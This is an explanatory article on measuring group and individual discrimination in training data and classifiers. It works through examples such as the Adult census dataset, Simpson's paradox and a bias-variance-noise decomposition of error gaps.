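# Discrimination in training datasets and how it passes into trained models: group versus individual discrimination

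## What discrimination in a dataset means, for groups and for individuals

Machine learning models now help banks decide who gets a loan, employers decide whom to interview, and courts decide whom to release before trial. A computer derives the rules of such a model from records of past decisions, outcomes, texts or pictures. These records can disadvantage people by sex, race, age or another characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Discrimination here means a disadvantage of this kind, whether in the records of a training dataset or in the predictions of a trained model. A model may repeat, increase or reduce the discrimination in its data, or produce discrimination that was not in the data.

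Group discrimination is a difference between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes, or of errors, that legitimate reasons do not explain. Individual discrimination is treating two people differently when they are alike in every respect that should matter. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). Computer scientists took up the subject in the mid-2000s under the name "discrimination-aware data mining". Their first measures compared groups, according to Binns in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), and measures that compare individuals came some years later. Both kinds are still in use.

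### How a classifier learns from records

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier's training data form a table in which each row describes one person. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and each of the other columns holds one attribute. A bank's table might list the income, savings, postcode and sex of every past borrower, with a label for whether that person repaid.

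Training adjusts a formula until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. In the usual setup, described in Charpentier's *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), the formula gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.6, a predicted default risk of 0.63 leads to refusal and one of 0.57 to approval. The bank then applies the same formula and threshold to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

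Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, distinguishes the training algorithm from the model it produces, which is what makes decisions about people. Most training algorithms rely on the records being correct and representative of the population, but don't check that they are. Suppose loan officers refused women they would have approved if the applicants had been men, and those decisions became the training labels. A model that refuses such women then matches the labels better than one that treats them like men, so training favours the model that refuses them.

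For this to count as discrimination, one outcome, called the favourable outcome, must be better for the person concerned, as a loan is better than a refusal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, divide the remaining columns into three types. A protected attribute, such as sex or race, is one that decisions should not depend on, according to a law or an analyst. An explanatory attribute is one that the analyst accepts as a legitimate reason for different outcomes. Profession is an example, since surgeons earn more than kitchen hands, and a fair comparison of men's and women's pay compares people in the same profession. All other columns are classed as other attributes. Some of these are proxy attributes, which are permitted characteristics that carry information about a protected one.

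The data alone don't show whether an attribute is protected or explanatory, so people have to decide. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat sex as protected in US census income records but as explanatory in German credit records. Profession is a good reason for a pay gap only if women had a fair chance of entering the better-paid professions.

Proxies are hard to list in advance, because an attribute may reveal a protected one only in some circumstances. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) accounts for this by formally defining an attribute q as a proxy for a protected attribute p if there is some context, a set of conditions mentioning neither of them, in which the value of q allows one to infer p. For example, a postcode may reveal almost everything about race in a segregated city but little in another. Finding proxies under this definition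 also depends on outside knowledge, because no attribute can count as a proxy for race if the analyst's background knowledge does not mention race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses "proxy" more loosely, for any correlated feature whose use can result in indirect discrimination, which is closer to what statistical tests can detect.

### Measuring discrimination against a group

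The simplest measure is the discrimination score:

score = P(favourable outcome | protected group) − P(favourable outcome | comparison group)

Here P(A | B) is the share of group B that gets outcome A. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 45% of older applicants do, the score for the younger group is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. A score of zero means both groups get loans at the same rate. Some papers, including Žliobaitė's survey, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive score means the group is at a disadvantage.

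The raw score counts every difference as discrimination, whatever its cause. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example of how this can mislead. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) reports that women won a smaller share of places overall than men, but within departments they did as well as men and in some cases slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates for both sexes.

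An analyst who accepts the department as an explanatory attribute therefore calculates the score separately among people who share it, and averages the results by the size of each subset:

adjusted score = Σₑ (nₑ / N) × [P(favourable | protected, e) − P(favourable | comparison, e)]

Each e is one combination of explanatory attributes, nₑ is the number of people who have it, and N is the number of people in the whole dataset. The remaining difference is the part that the explanatory attributes do not account for.

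The average score can hide as much discrimination as the raw score. In an invented example from Liu and colleagues, 10 of 50 women and 15 of 75 men have high incomes, which is 20% of each group, so the raw score is zero. When the same 125 people are split by employment sector, the score is 0.22 in one sector, in women's favour, and −0.24 in the other. The sectors are almost equal in size, so the average, or adjusted score, is about −0.01. Liu and colleagues therefore also test each subset separately, and count it as showing group discrimination if its score is further from zero than a threshold the analyst chooses (0.05 in their experiments).

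Under their definitions, a model that takes only explanatory attributes as inputs always has an adjusted score of zero, because everyone within a subset gets the same prediction. Whoever chooses the explanatory attributes therefore largely decides how much discrimination there is to find.

Other group tests compare the model's errors across groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes equalised odds, which requires groups to have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags as having it) and the same true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom it correctly flags). Such tests allow groups to differ in base rate, the share of each group that actually has the outcome. But they depend on accurate labels, because a prediction counts as an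 error when it differs from what the dataset recorded.

### Measuring discrimination against an individual

One way to define individual discrimination starts from similarity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that a small distance between two people go with an equally small distance between their outcomes:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The similarity measure d gives the distance between persons x and y for the decision, from 0 for people who count as the same to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. M(x) is the set of chances the model gives x, one for each outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

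The formula uses probabilities because a hard cut-off always treats some pair of similar people differently. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) prove this for any rule that makes definite decisions and doesn't give everyone the same one. Real lenders do use cut-offs, so in practice the test is whether the pairs a cut-off separates differ in something that matters.

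Individual fairness then depends on how similarity is measured. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their approach. Credit scores are a crude existing example. Binns shows that even a simple comparison can require a judgement about fairness. Two applicants have the same exam mark, but one of them sat the exam in a second language. A policymaker may count them as equal, or may rank the second-language candidate higher, reasoning that the same mark under a handicap points to greater ability.

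The other definition uses counterfactual pairs, which are two records identical except for the protected attribute or a signal of it, such as a name. It therefore needs no general measure of similarity. Žliobaitė calls this the "twin test". Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, automate it for software. Their tool submits an application, changes only the race, resubmits it and compares the decisions. It measures discrimination as the share of possible applications for which the decision changes. The test doesn't require knowing which decision was correct, because different decisions for otherwise identical applicants are sufficient evidence. In Dwork and colleagues' terms, the two people in a counterfactual pair are at distance zero.

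The pair test has a weakness, because a rule that never receives the protected attribute passes automatically. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Changing the race on a form while keeping the car red does not change the premium. Kusner and colleagues instead ask what the premium would have been if the same driver, with the same temperament, had belonged to another race all along. That person might have bought a blue car and paid less, so the rule fails their test.

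Their test makes the strong assumption that we have a causal model, a set of equations stating what race does and does not influence. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before applying the test, someone must also choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. The simple pair test needs far fewer assumptions, but it also reveals less.

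### Two lenders

Neither kind of discrimination implies the other, as two hypothetical lenders show. Each receives applications from 50 people in a protected group and 50 in a comparison group. Here, "qualified" takes into account everything that should matter for a loan.

| Lender | Group | Qualified | Unqualified | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Comparison | 25 | 25 | the 25 qualified | 50% |
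| First | Protected | 25 | 25 | the 25 unqualified | 50% |
| Second | Comparison | 40 | 10 | the 40 qualified | 80% |
| Second | Protected | 10 | 40 | the 10 qualified | 20% |

The first lender has a discrimination score of zero, yet it refuses 25 qualified people from the protected group and approves 25 people exactly like them from the comparison group. It does the reverse with unqualified people. The adjusted score is also zero, because it averages −1 among the qualified and +1 among the unqualified. Comparing errors would reveal the discrimination, since the lender approves all the unqualified people in the protected group and none in the comparison group. That comparison requires correct records of who was qualified.

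Two groups can be selected at the same rate even when the members of one are chosen badly. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm deliberately picks the wrong members of a group to give the group a bad track record, and a milder version in which a careless firm picks members at random. Galhotra and colleagues imagine software that lends to a random 30% of one race and to the 30% of another race with the most savings. In each case the rates match, but the loans produce repayment records that make the badly selected group look like a poor risk, and the next model trains on those records.

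The second lender approves every qualified applicant and no one else. People with the same qualifications always get the same answer, so there is no individual discrimination by this measure of similarity, but the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates a rule can produce while respecting a similarity measure equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution of people into the other's. Here 60% of one group would have to move a distance of 1, from unqualified to qualified, so the largest possible gap is 0.6, which is the gap this lender produces. When the groups have the same distribution, treating similar individuals similarly guarantees parity between groups. That guarantee weakens as the distributions move further apart.

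Whether the −0.6 is group discrimination depends on whether qualification is a legitimate reason for the gap. If it is, the adjusted score is zero. If the lender's idea of "qualified" results from unfair treatment, the gap remains unexplained. Scholars disagree about whether group and individual fairness conflict in principle or only when applied carelessly. German credit records help illustrate this dispute.

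### How discrimination gets into a dataset

Sometimes the discrimination is in the labels. When the labels are past human decisions, the model learns to imitate the people who made them, including their prejudices. This happens, for example, when a medical school automates its old admissions choices. In other datasets, the label stands in for something that nobody measured. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people whom the police are more likely to arrest for the same act will appear more criminal in the data. The same problem arises when health spending is recorded in place of health need.

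In other cases, the problem is which rows the dataset contains. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether people reoffend only if it releases them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two ways to fill this gap, both doubtful. One is to extend the pattern among accepted people to rejected people, for whom there may be no comparable cases. The other is to assume that everyone rejected would have failed. Fraud records have the same defect because investigators find fraud only where they look, as with welfare checks in Rotterdam. Such selective recording distorts what the data show about a group. A group can also be under-represented, to the point of being nearly absent from the data. Mehrabi and colleagues cite ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that draws heavily on Western countries. Training reduces total error, so mistakes about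 a small group have little effect on the result, which is a particular concern for systems that analyse faces.

Ordinary attributes can carry discrimination too, because some act as proxies that let a model sort people by race or sex without a column for either. The classic case is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Dwork and colleagues warn that months of online activity may encode group membership so thoroughly that deleting the obvious fields does not hide it. In collections of text and images, discrimination may take the form of associations rather than decisions about applicants. For example, names may appear beside some occupations more than others, or pictures may link one sex with certain activities. A language model later used to screen résumés has learned from text of this kind.

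These forms combine. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts crime from neighbourhood and arrest records. Segregated housing makes the neighbourhood a proxy for race, heavier policing there produces more arrests, and the city uses arrests as a measure of crime.

### When the records are accurate

The last form of discrimination can occur even when the data are measured accurately. Mehrabi and colleagues mention a 2018 image search for women chief executives that returned few pictures of women, reflecting the fact that women led only about 5% of Fortune 500 companies at the time. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, and distinguish it from statistical bias, which comes from poor sampling or measurement. They suggest that even a perfect record of crime would contain societal bias, because society also decides what counts as a crime.

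Some people deny that such a record is discriminatory. Friedler and colleagues trace the disagreement to assumptions about how much recorded features, such as test scores, differ from the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability or diligence. Nobody can observe this difference. Under the view they call "what you see is what you get", the recorded features describe people accurately, and a fair rule treats people with similar features alike. Under the view they call "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so any difference between their recorded features is a distortion.

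On one view, the second lender's policy is sound; on the other, its score of −0.6 measures how badly the records misrepresent the protected group. Each view's remedy does harm if the other view is correct. Friedler and colleagues show that if the groups really differ, equal approval rates would penalise members of the better-qualified group. If the files are distorted, treating applicants with similar files alike passes the distortion on. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates why data are seldom enough to decide between the views. If the police arrest one group far more often for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between groups even where true reoffending is equal, and the true rate is typically impossible to measure.

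Better measurement would not end the dispute, because "we're all equal" has a second reading. Friedler and colleagues allow that the groups may in fact differ, and that a decision-maker should still treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances such as a poor neighbourhood school. Binns connects this with luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that inequalities are unjust when they result from bad luck and acceptable when they result from free choices. Luck egalitarians disagree about whether natural talent is luck. Evidence can show whether a test measures ability equally well in both groups, but people who agree on all the data can still disagree about who should bear the consequences of a bad school.

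Tests for individual discrimination involve the same choice. Dwork and colleagues compare people as they are, though they allow adjustments, such as adding points to disadvantaged students' admission test scores. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares people as they would be in a world without the unjust differences. Two applicants with unequal files today may be equals in that world, in which case a rule that treats them differently would be discriminatory.

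### Direct, indirect and statistical discrimination

Lawyers and economists use an older set of terms, which describe how a disadvantage comes about. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Žliobaitė gives the example of owners who will not rent to a tenant of a minority race. Indirect discrimination comes from a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a club that accepts only a driving licence as identification excludes people with impaired sight, who cannot get one. American legal writers often call this "discrimination by proxy", while British ones call it "indirect discrimination", and each legal system has its own tests for when a disadvantage is unlawful. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes direct and indirect discrimination as different causal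 paths from the protected attribute to the decision, one direct and the other through something else, such as a postcode.

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for unequal treatment that comes from reasoning about group averages, without ill will. Charpentier traces the idea to Edmund Phelps, who argued in 1972 that much of what people call racism could come from the impersonal pursuit of profit. An employer who avoids hiring young women because some of them will take maternity leave discriminates statistically, and so does a police officer who stops members of one group more often because its average offending rate is higher. The economist Gary Becker defended such profiling where it is efficient but granted that it is unfair to the many innocent people it affects. Charpentier notes that in European law the right to equal treatment belongs to the individual, not the group,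 so treating a person according to a correct group average can still be wrong.

Charpentier classes statistical discrimination as indirect, but his own examples suggest that it can also be direct, because the employer and the officer both act on the protected attribute itself. A bank that judges applicants by the average repayment rate in their postcode is an example of the indirect form. Trained models are prone to both forms because they apply to each person what was true on average of similar people in the records. They do so more consistently and on a larger scale than any single official.

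Removing the protected column before training stops a model from using it directly, but the model can still use related features such as car colour or postcode. Kusner and colleagues show that removing the column can even make discrimination worse. In their insurance example, a simple linear model that receives both race and car colour learns to cancel the misleading part of the colour, while a model that receives only the colour overcharges one race. Žliobaitė would keep the protected attribute out of the finished rule but leave it available during training, because nobody can calculate a discrimination score or correct for discrimination without it in the historical data.

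## Census income records: does a model inherit the discrimination in its data?

To study how a model changes the discrimination in its data, researchers need public records that include sex and race. Most fairness research on tables of records has used one such dataset, Adult. It has 48,842 rows, each describing one American adult in 1994, and its 14 attributes include age, sex, race, education and occupation. The label records whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, which counts as the favourable outcome. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women in its version of the dataset earned more than $50,000. The discrimination score for women is therefore about −0.20.

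The gap in who earns more than $50,000 reflects decisions by many different people about pay, hiring, schooling and family life, and the records do not show which of those decisions were unfair. A model trained on these records can do harm once someone uses it, for example to estimate what salary a job applicant could expect elsewhere.

### The Adult dataset and its replacement

The Adult dataset's documentation mentions only a "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared its columns with more than 400 candidate variables and identified the source as the Current Population Survey, a monthly US Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households. The earliest fairness paper they found that uses Adult dates from 2009 and chose the dataset partly for its protected attributes. An influential 2013 method also used Adult, and later researchers compared their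 own methods with that one. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used the dataset.

The dataset's main fault, according to Ding and colleagues, is its income threshold of $50,000, when the median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 76% of all people earned less than the threshold, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model can therefore be right about nearly nine women in ten by predicting a low income for every woman. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted attributes to give a probability, is right about 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, so it seems to work best for the disadvantaged groups if judged by accuracy alone.

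Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes and moved the income threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. The gap between groups changed with the threshold, and so did the accuracy lost by closing it. Giving groups equal rates of favourable predictions reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult may lose much more on the same people with a different threshold.

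"Retiring Adult" introduces ACSIncome as a replacement for the Adult dataset. It has about 1.66 million records from the 2018 American Community Survey, with versions for each state and for each year from 2014 to 2018. Results varied greatly by place. A model adjusted to give Black and white people equal rates in one state could give them different rates in another. Like Adult, ACSIncome covers only the United States.

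The Adult dataset is still widely used. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 48 studies that use it and ranks it and the German credit records as the most common choices. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) takes two of its six test tasks from it. But results from one dataset may not hold for another. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues applied seven methods for reducing discrimination to 44 datasets, training 5,440 models, and found that no method was consistently best.

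### How combining groups hides or creates a gap

Liu and colleagues used the Adult dataset and three others to compare the discrimination in records with the discrimination in models' predictions. The result of such a comparison depends on how the analyst divides the people, as the counts in their invented example of 125 people show.

| | Women with high income | Men with high income | Score for women |
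|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | 9 of 29 | 3 of 33 | +0.22 |
| The other sector | 1 of 21 | 12 of 42 | −0.24 |
| Both together | 10 of 50 | 15 of 75 | 0 |

In what statisticians call Simpson's paradox, a comparison of whole groups disagrees with comparisons of their parts. Groups can also have nearly equal rates in each part but unequal rates overall, as in this example built with a method from the same paper. One office approves 80 of 200 women and 40 of 100 men, which is 40% of each. A stricter office approves 4 of 100 women and 4 of 200 men. The scores are 0 and +0.02, both below the threshold of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues use. Together, the offices approve 28% of women and about 15% of men, a score of +0.13, because most women applied to the more lenient office and most men to the stricter one.

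The same thing happens inside a decision tree, a classifier that sorts people into final groups, called leaves, using a series of tests such as whether they went to university. Everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction, so the score within each leaf is zero. The whole tree can still have a large score if a higher share of men than of women reach the leaves with favourable predictions.

### Fair data, unequal predictions

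A second invented example has only four people. The model is not allowed to use sex, so it has to predict the outcome from a measure of performance.

| Person | Performance | Recorded outcome | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | High | Favourable | Favourable |
| Woman B | Low | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Man A | Low | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Man B | Low | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

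In the records, one of the two women and one of the two men have the favourable outcome, so the score is 0. The most accurate rule available predicts a favourable outcome only for high performers, and it is right about three of the four people. It predicts the favourable outcome for one woman and neither man, so its score is +0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can discriminate even if its training data are fair.

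If performance is what should matter, an individual test leads to the opposite conclusion. Man A and Woman B performed equally, but only he has the favourable outcome in the records. The model treats them alike, which removes an instance of individual discrimination but creates a gap between the groups.

### Experiments with five classifiers

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues reduced every attribute to two values, for example by splitting age in Adult at 45. They treated age, national origin, race and sex as protected, and accepted four attributes as explanatory: working in the private sector, having a professional occupation, working hours and university education. Comparing women and men who are alike in these four respects reduces the gap between them only slightly, from about 0.20 to 0.17.

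They then trained five common types of classifier: a decision tree, a Bayes network, a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine. In another experiment, they trained the same five types after changing the labels with an existing method that makes the rates of favourable outcomes for women and men nearly equal. The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction.

| Training data | Score of the data | Scores of the five classifiers | Classifiers' error rates |
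|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 19% |
| Canadian census | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 27% to 28% |
| Adult, relabelled | 0.007 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 7% to 11% |
| Canadian census, relabelled | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 | 4% |

For the original labels, the table shows the largest adjusted score among the protected attributes, which is for sex in the Adult data and age in the Canadian data. For the changed labels, it shows the raw score for sex. Liu and colleagues calculated every score on the classifier's training records, so the results don't show how the classifiers would treat new people.

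On the original Adult data, the classifiers reproduce almost the whole gap on average, but they concentrate it among fewer people. In the records, every subset of comparable people has a gap larger than 0.05. In the predictions, only about a third of people are in subsets with a gap that large, but the gap in those subsets averages between 0.46 and 0.49. This is probably because the classifiers predict a low income for almost everyone in the other subsets, which leaves no gap in them.

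The most surprising result comes from the relabelled Adult data. Liu and colleagues describe the classifiers' scores as 13 to 33 times that of the data. These ratios are high mainly because the data's score, 0.007, is so close to zero, but the absolute increase of 0.09 to 0.24 is still large. A plausible cause is that relabelling changed some outcomes without changing the people's occupations or education. The classifiers could then learn the general link between those attributes and income, and miss many of the individual corrections.

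A discrimination score is only informative alongside the model's error rate, because a model that gives everyone the same answer always scores zero. The support vector machine trained on German credit records approved everyone, so it scored zero even though it misclassified the 30% of applicants whose applications had failed.

### How far a model can depart from its data

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that the discrimination of a model is "independent" of the discrimination in its training data, unless the model makes no errors at all. Their own formulas show a closer connection. Within any group, the number of favourable predictions equals the number of favourable labels, plus the people wrongly predicted to have the favourable outcome (false positives), minus the people wrongly predicted not to have it (false negatives). Dividing by the size of each group and subtracting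 one group from the other gives:

model's score = data's score + (FPₚ − FNₚ) / nₚ − (FP꜀ − FN꜀) / n꜀

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives, n is the group size, and p and c stand for the protected and comparison groups. When an analyst uses explanatory attributes, the equation holds within each subset and therefore for the weighted average. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) proves the same relation and calls the difference between the two scores the "error bias".

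The equation holds in an example from Liu and colleagues with 6 women and 8 men. The records show a favourable outcome for 1 woman and 6 men, so the score is 1/6 − 6/8 = −0.58. A model makes one mistake, predicting an unfavourable outcome for that woman. The women's term is (0 − 1)/6 = −0.17 and the men's is zero, so the model's score is −0.58 − 0.17 = −0.75. Calculating the score directly from the predictions gives the same result, 0/6 − 6/8 = −0.75.

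Errors can also reduce the gap between women and men. Another model in the example gives the favourable outcome to 3 of the 6 women and 4 of the 8 men, so its discrimination score is zero. That is two more women and two fewer men than in the data, so the model makes at least four errors among the 14 people.

The equation also limits how far the scores can differ. In each group, false positives minus false negatives cannot exceed the total number of errors in size. Therefore:

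|model's score − data's score| ≤ error rateₚ + error rate꜀

If the data have a score of −0.20 and the model misclassifies 5% of each group, the model's score must lie between −0.30 and −0.10. The data do not determine the model's score, but a model that is accurate for both groups must score close to the data. "Independent" is therefore too strong, since knowing one of two independent quantities would not help us predict the other. Liu and colleagues' proof relies on an extreme case in which the model scores 1 whatever the data contain. Two of the counts printed in the proof seem to be swapped, but the case is possible, since a model can predict the favourable outcome for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. On most datasets, such a model would make a great many errors.

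The limit depends on the error rate in each group, so a low overall error rate does not guarantee a small change in the score. Women make up about 32% of Adult. The Bayes network trained on the relabelled data misclassified about 11% of all people. If all of them had been women, it would have misclassified about 34% of women, and its score could have moved by up to 0.34. It actually moved by about 0.24. With a smaller protected group, the score could move even further while overall accuracy remained high.

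In the relabelled Canadian data, by contrast, the error rate was only 4% and no score moved by more than about 0.01. But a high error rate does not always change the scores much. The classifiers trained on the original Adult labels misclassified 19% of people, but their errors nearly cancelled out in the comparison between groups.

If the labels themselves are unfair, a model that matches them closely must have almost the same discrimination score as the labels, so the limit gives no reason to think the model is fair.

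### When the explanatory attributes decide the result

A model that uses only explanatory attributes has an adjusted score of zero whatever the data contain, because it gives comparable people the same prediction. The zero follows from how the score is defined, so it is not evidence that the model is fair.

In the four-person example, the verdict on the model depends on whether the analyst accepts performance as an explanatory attribute. Suppose the analyst does. Among the three low performers, the one woman has an unfavourable recorded outcome and one of the two men has a favourable one, which gives a score of −0.5. The high performer is a woman with no man to compare her with, so her subset scores zero by Liu and colleagues' convention. The weighted average for the data is therefore −0.5 × 3/4 = −0.375, and the model scores 0. Without this attribute, the data scored 0 and the model 0.5.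 From the same records and predictions, an analyst who rejects the attribute would blame the model, while one who accepts it would say that the model had removed the discrimination in the data.

The same reasoning may explain why the support vector machine scored zero on the Canadian census. Liu and colleagues say that it gave everyone the same prediction, but such a model would have been wrong about 34% of people, and this one was wrong about 28%. It more likely relied almost entirely on explanatory attributes, such as education and full-time work, and so scored zero by definition.

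Adding explanatory attributes generally lowered the scores of the datasets too, because each one justifies part of the difference. It also divides people into smaller subsets, whose scores can be extreme. One subset of the German credit records has five people, with a favourable outcome for all three in one group and neither of the two in the other. Its score is 1, the highest possible, but five people are too few to show much about how lenders behave. An analyst who accepts many attributes as legitimate therefore risks finding large gaps that are due to chance.

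### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, compare errors instead of favourable predictions, and ask why a model is wrong more often about one group than about another. They imagine drawing many training datasets of the same size from one population and training a model on each. Two reference points then help to explain the errors. The main prediction for a person is the one that most of these models give. The optimal prediction is the best guess that anyone could make from the recorded attributes. The expected error rate of a group is a sum of three parts:

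error rate = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even in the optimal prediction. If two people have identical records but only one earns more than $50,000, no model can be right about both. Bias is the error from main predictions that differ from the optimal ones, as happens when a model is too simple for the pattern. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice. Variance is the error from individual models that differ from the main prediction because they learned from different samples. For yes-or-no predictions, noise and variance carry weights, because departing from a wrong prediction can produce a correct one.

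The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = |(noiseₚ − noise꜀) + (biasₚ − bias꜀) + (varianceₚ − variance꜀)|

Each part of the gap has its own remedy. A difference in bias calls for a more flexible model that can fit both groups. A difference in variance often comes from having too few records of one group, and collecting more can help. Reducing noise takes new attributes that distinguish between people who look identical in the existing ones, since more records do not reduce it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, a model without new attributes can be expected to have equal error rates only if it has more bias or variance than the optimal model, which makes some of its predictions worse.

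Chen and colleagues used 32,561 Adult census records to test a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They withheld sex from the model and measured its errors on records it had not seen. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000 and 38.8% of such men. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of the women who earned less and 11.1% of such men. Overall, it was wrong more often about men, by 8.5 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.9 points, even though it was more likely to underestimate high-earning women. Whether the model is worse for women or men therefore depends on which error is measured.

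The earlier equation links these error rates to the discrimination score. In Ceccon and colleagues' income figures, which come from a slightly different version of the data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have a favourable result. Applying the error rates reduces these shares to about 27% and 9%, so the model's score is about −0.18, compared with −0.20 in the data. Most of the gap remains, but a counterfactual pair test would detect no discrimination because sex was not one of the model's inputs.

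More records helped up to a point. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference between the sexes in missed high earners by 40%. To estimate what unlimited records would achieve, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the error rates:

error rate = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that remains no matter how many records there are. With unlimited data, the estimated difference in missed high earners would still be about 4 percentage points, and the estimated difference in false positives about 8, almost the same as with the full dataset.

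Noise seems to account for much of what is left. One method puts it at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, though another gives overlapping ranges. The income threshold probably contributes to this difference. Only about one woman in nine earns more than $50,000, so guessing "less" is usually right and women's incomes look easy to predict. The difference might change with a lower threshold.

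To find out which attributes might be missing, Chen and colleagues looked for types of people for whom the gap between men and women was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The category "manager" may predict men's pay better than women's, in which case recording the kind of management job could reduce the gap. They had no such data to test this. In a separate study of book reviews, by contrast, they estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex might eliminate the gap.

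Ding and colleagues found that a much larger dataset did not narrow the gap between white and Black people. Their rebuilt version of Adult has 49,531 records, and a model trained on it identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, a difference of 11.5 points. With about 1.6 million records from 2018, the difference was 14.8 points. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records can remove much of the variance, but after 50,000 there may be little left to remove, and adding records does not reduce noise. The comparison is also an imperfect test of the effect of dataset size, because the two datasets come from different surveys, 24 years apart, and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018.

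Chen and colleagues deliberately leave prejudice in the labels out of their analysis. Their method, like other comparisons of errors, can explain why a model is less accurate for one group, but it cannot show whether the labels were fair.

### Does the fault lie in the data or in the learning?

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, claim that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data are unbiased. The four-person example disproves this for the discrimination score, one of their two measures. They also compared the gap in the training data with the gap in the predictions in 1,600 runs on five datasets, including Adult. When they trained on small random samples, larger gaps in the data usually went with larger gaps in the predictions.

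The link weakened with more training data, and Shome and colleagues suggest that models with enough data can avoid some of its bias. But large samples from one dataset hardly differ from each other. If the gap in the data is nearly the same in every run, it cannot explain much of the variation in the predictions, even if the model inherits the whole gap.

Other papers emphasise the learning process. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes several ways in which unbiased data can lead to harmful predictions. One is using a single model for everyone when the attributes relate to the outcome differently in different groups. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) divides error into noise, which it attributes to data collection, and bias and variance, which it attributes to modelling choices. This division is useful, but variance also depends on the number of records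 collected, and the same records may be enough for a simple model and too few for a complex one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing training data cannot make a model fair. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues support a weaker claim, that correcting the data removes some of a model's discrimination but not all of it. They built an artificial population from Adult, with a gap of 0.13 between the sexes, so that they could measure how a model would treat people outside its training data. They then changed the training labels until the gap in them was 0.004 or less. A decision tree trained on these labels still had a gap of between 0.06 and 0.07, about half of the original. When they also changed some of the tree's predictions at random to balance its errors, the gap fell to about 0.015.

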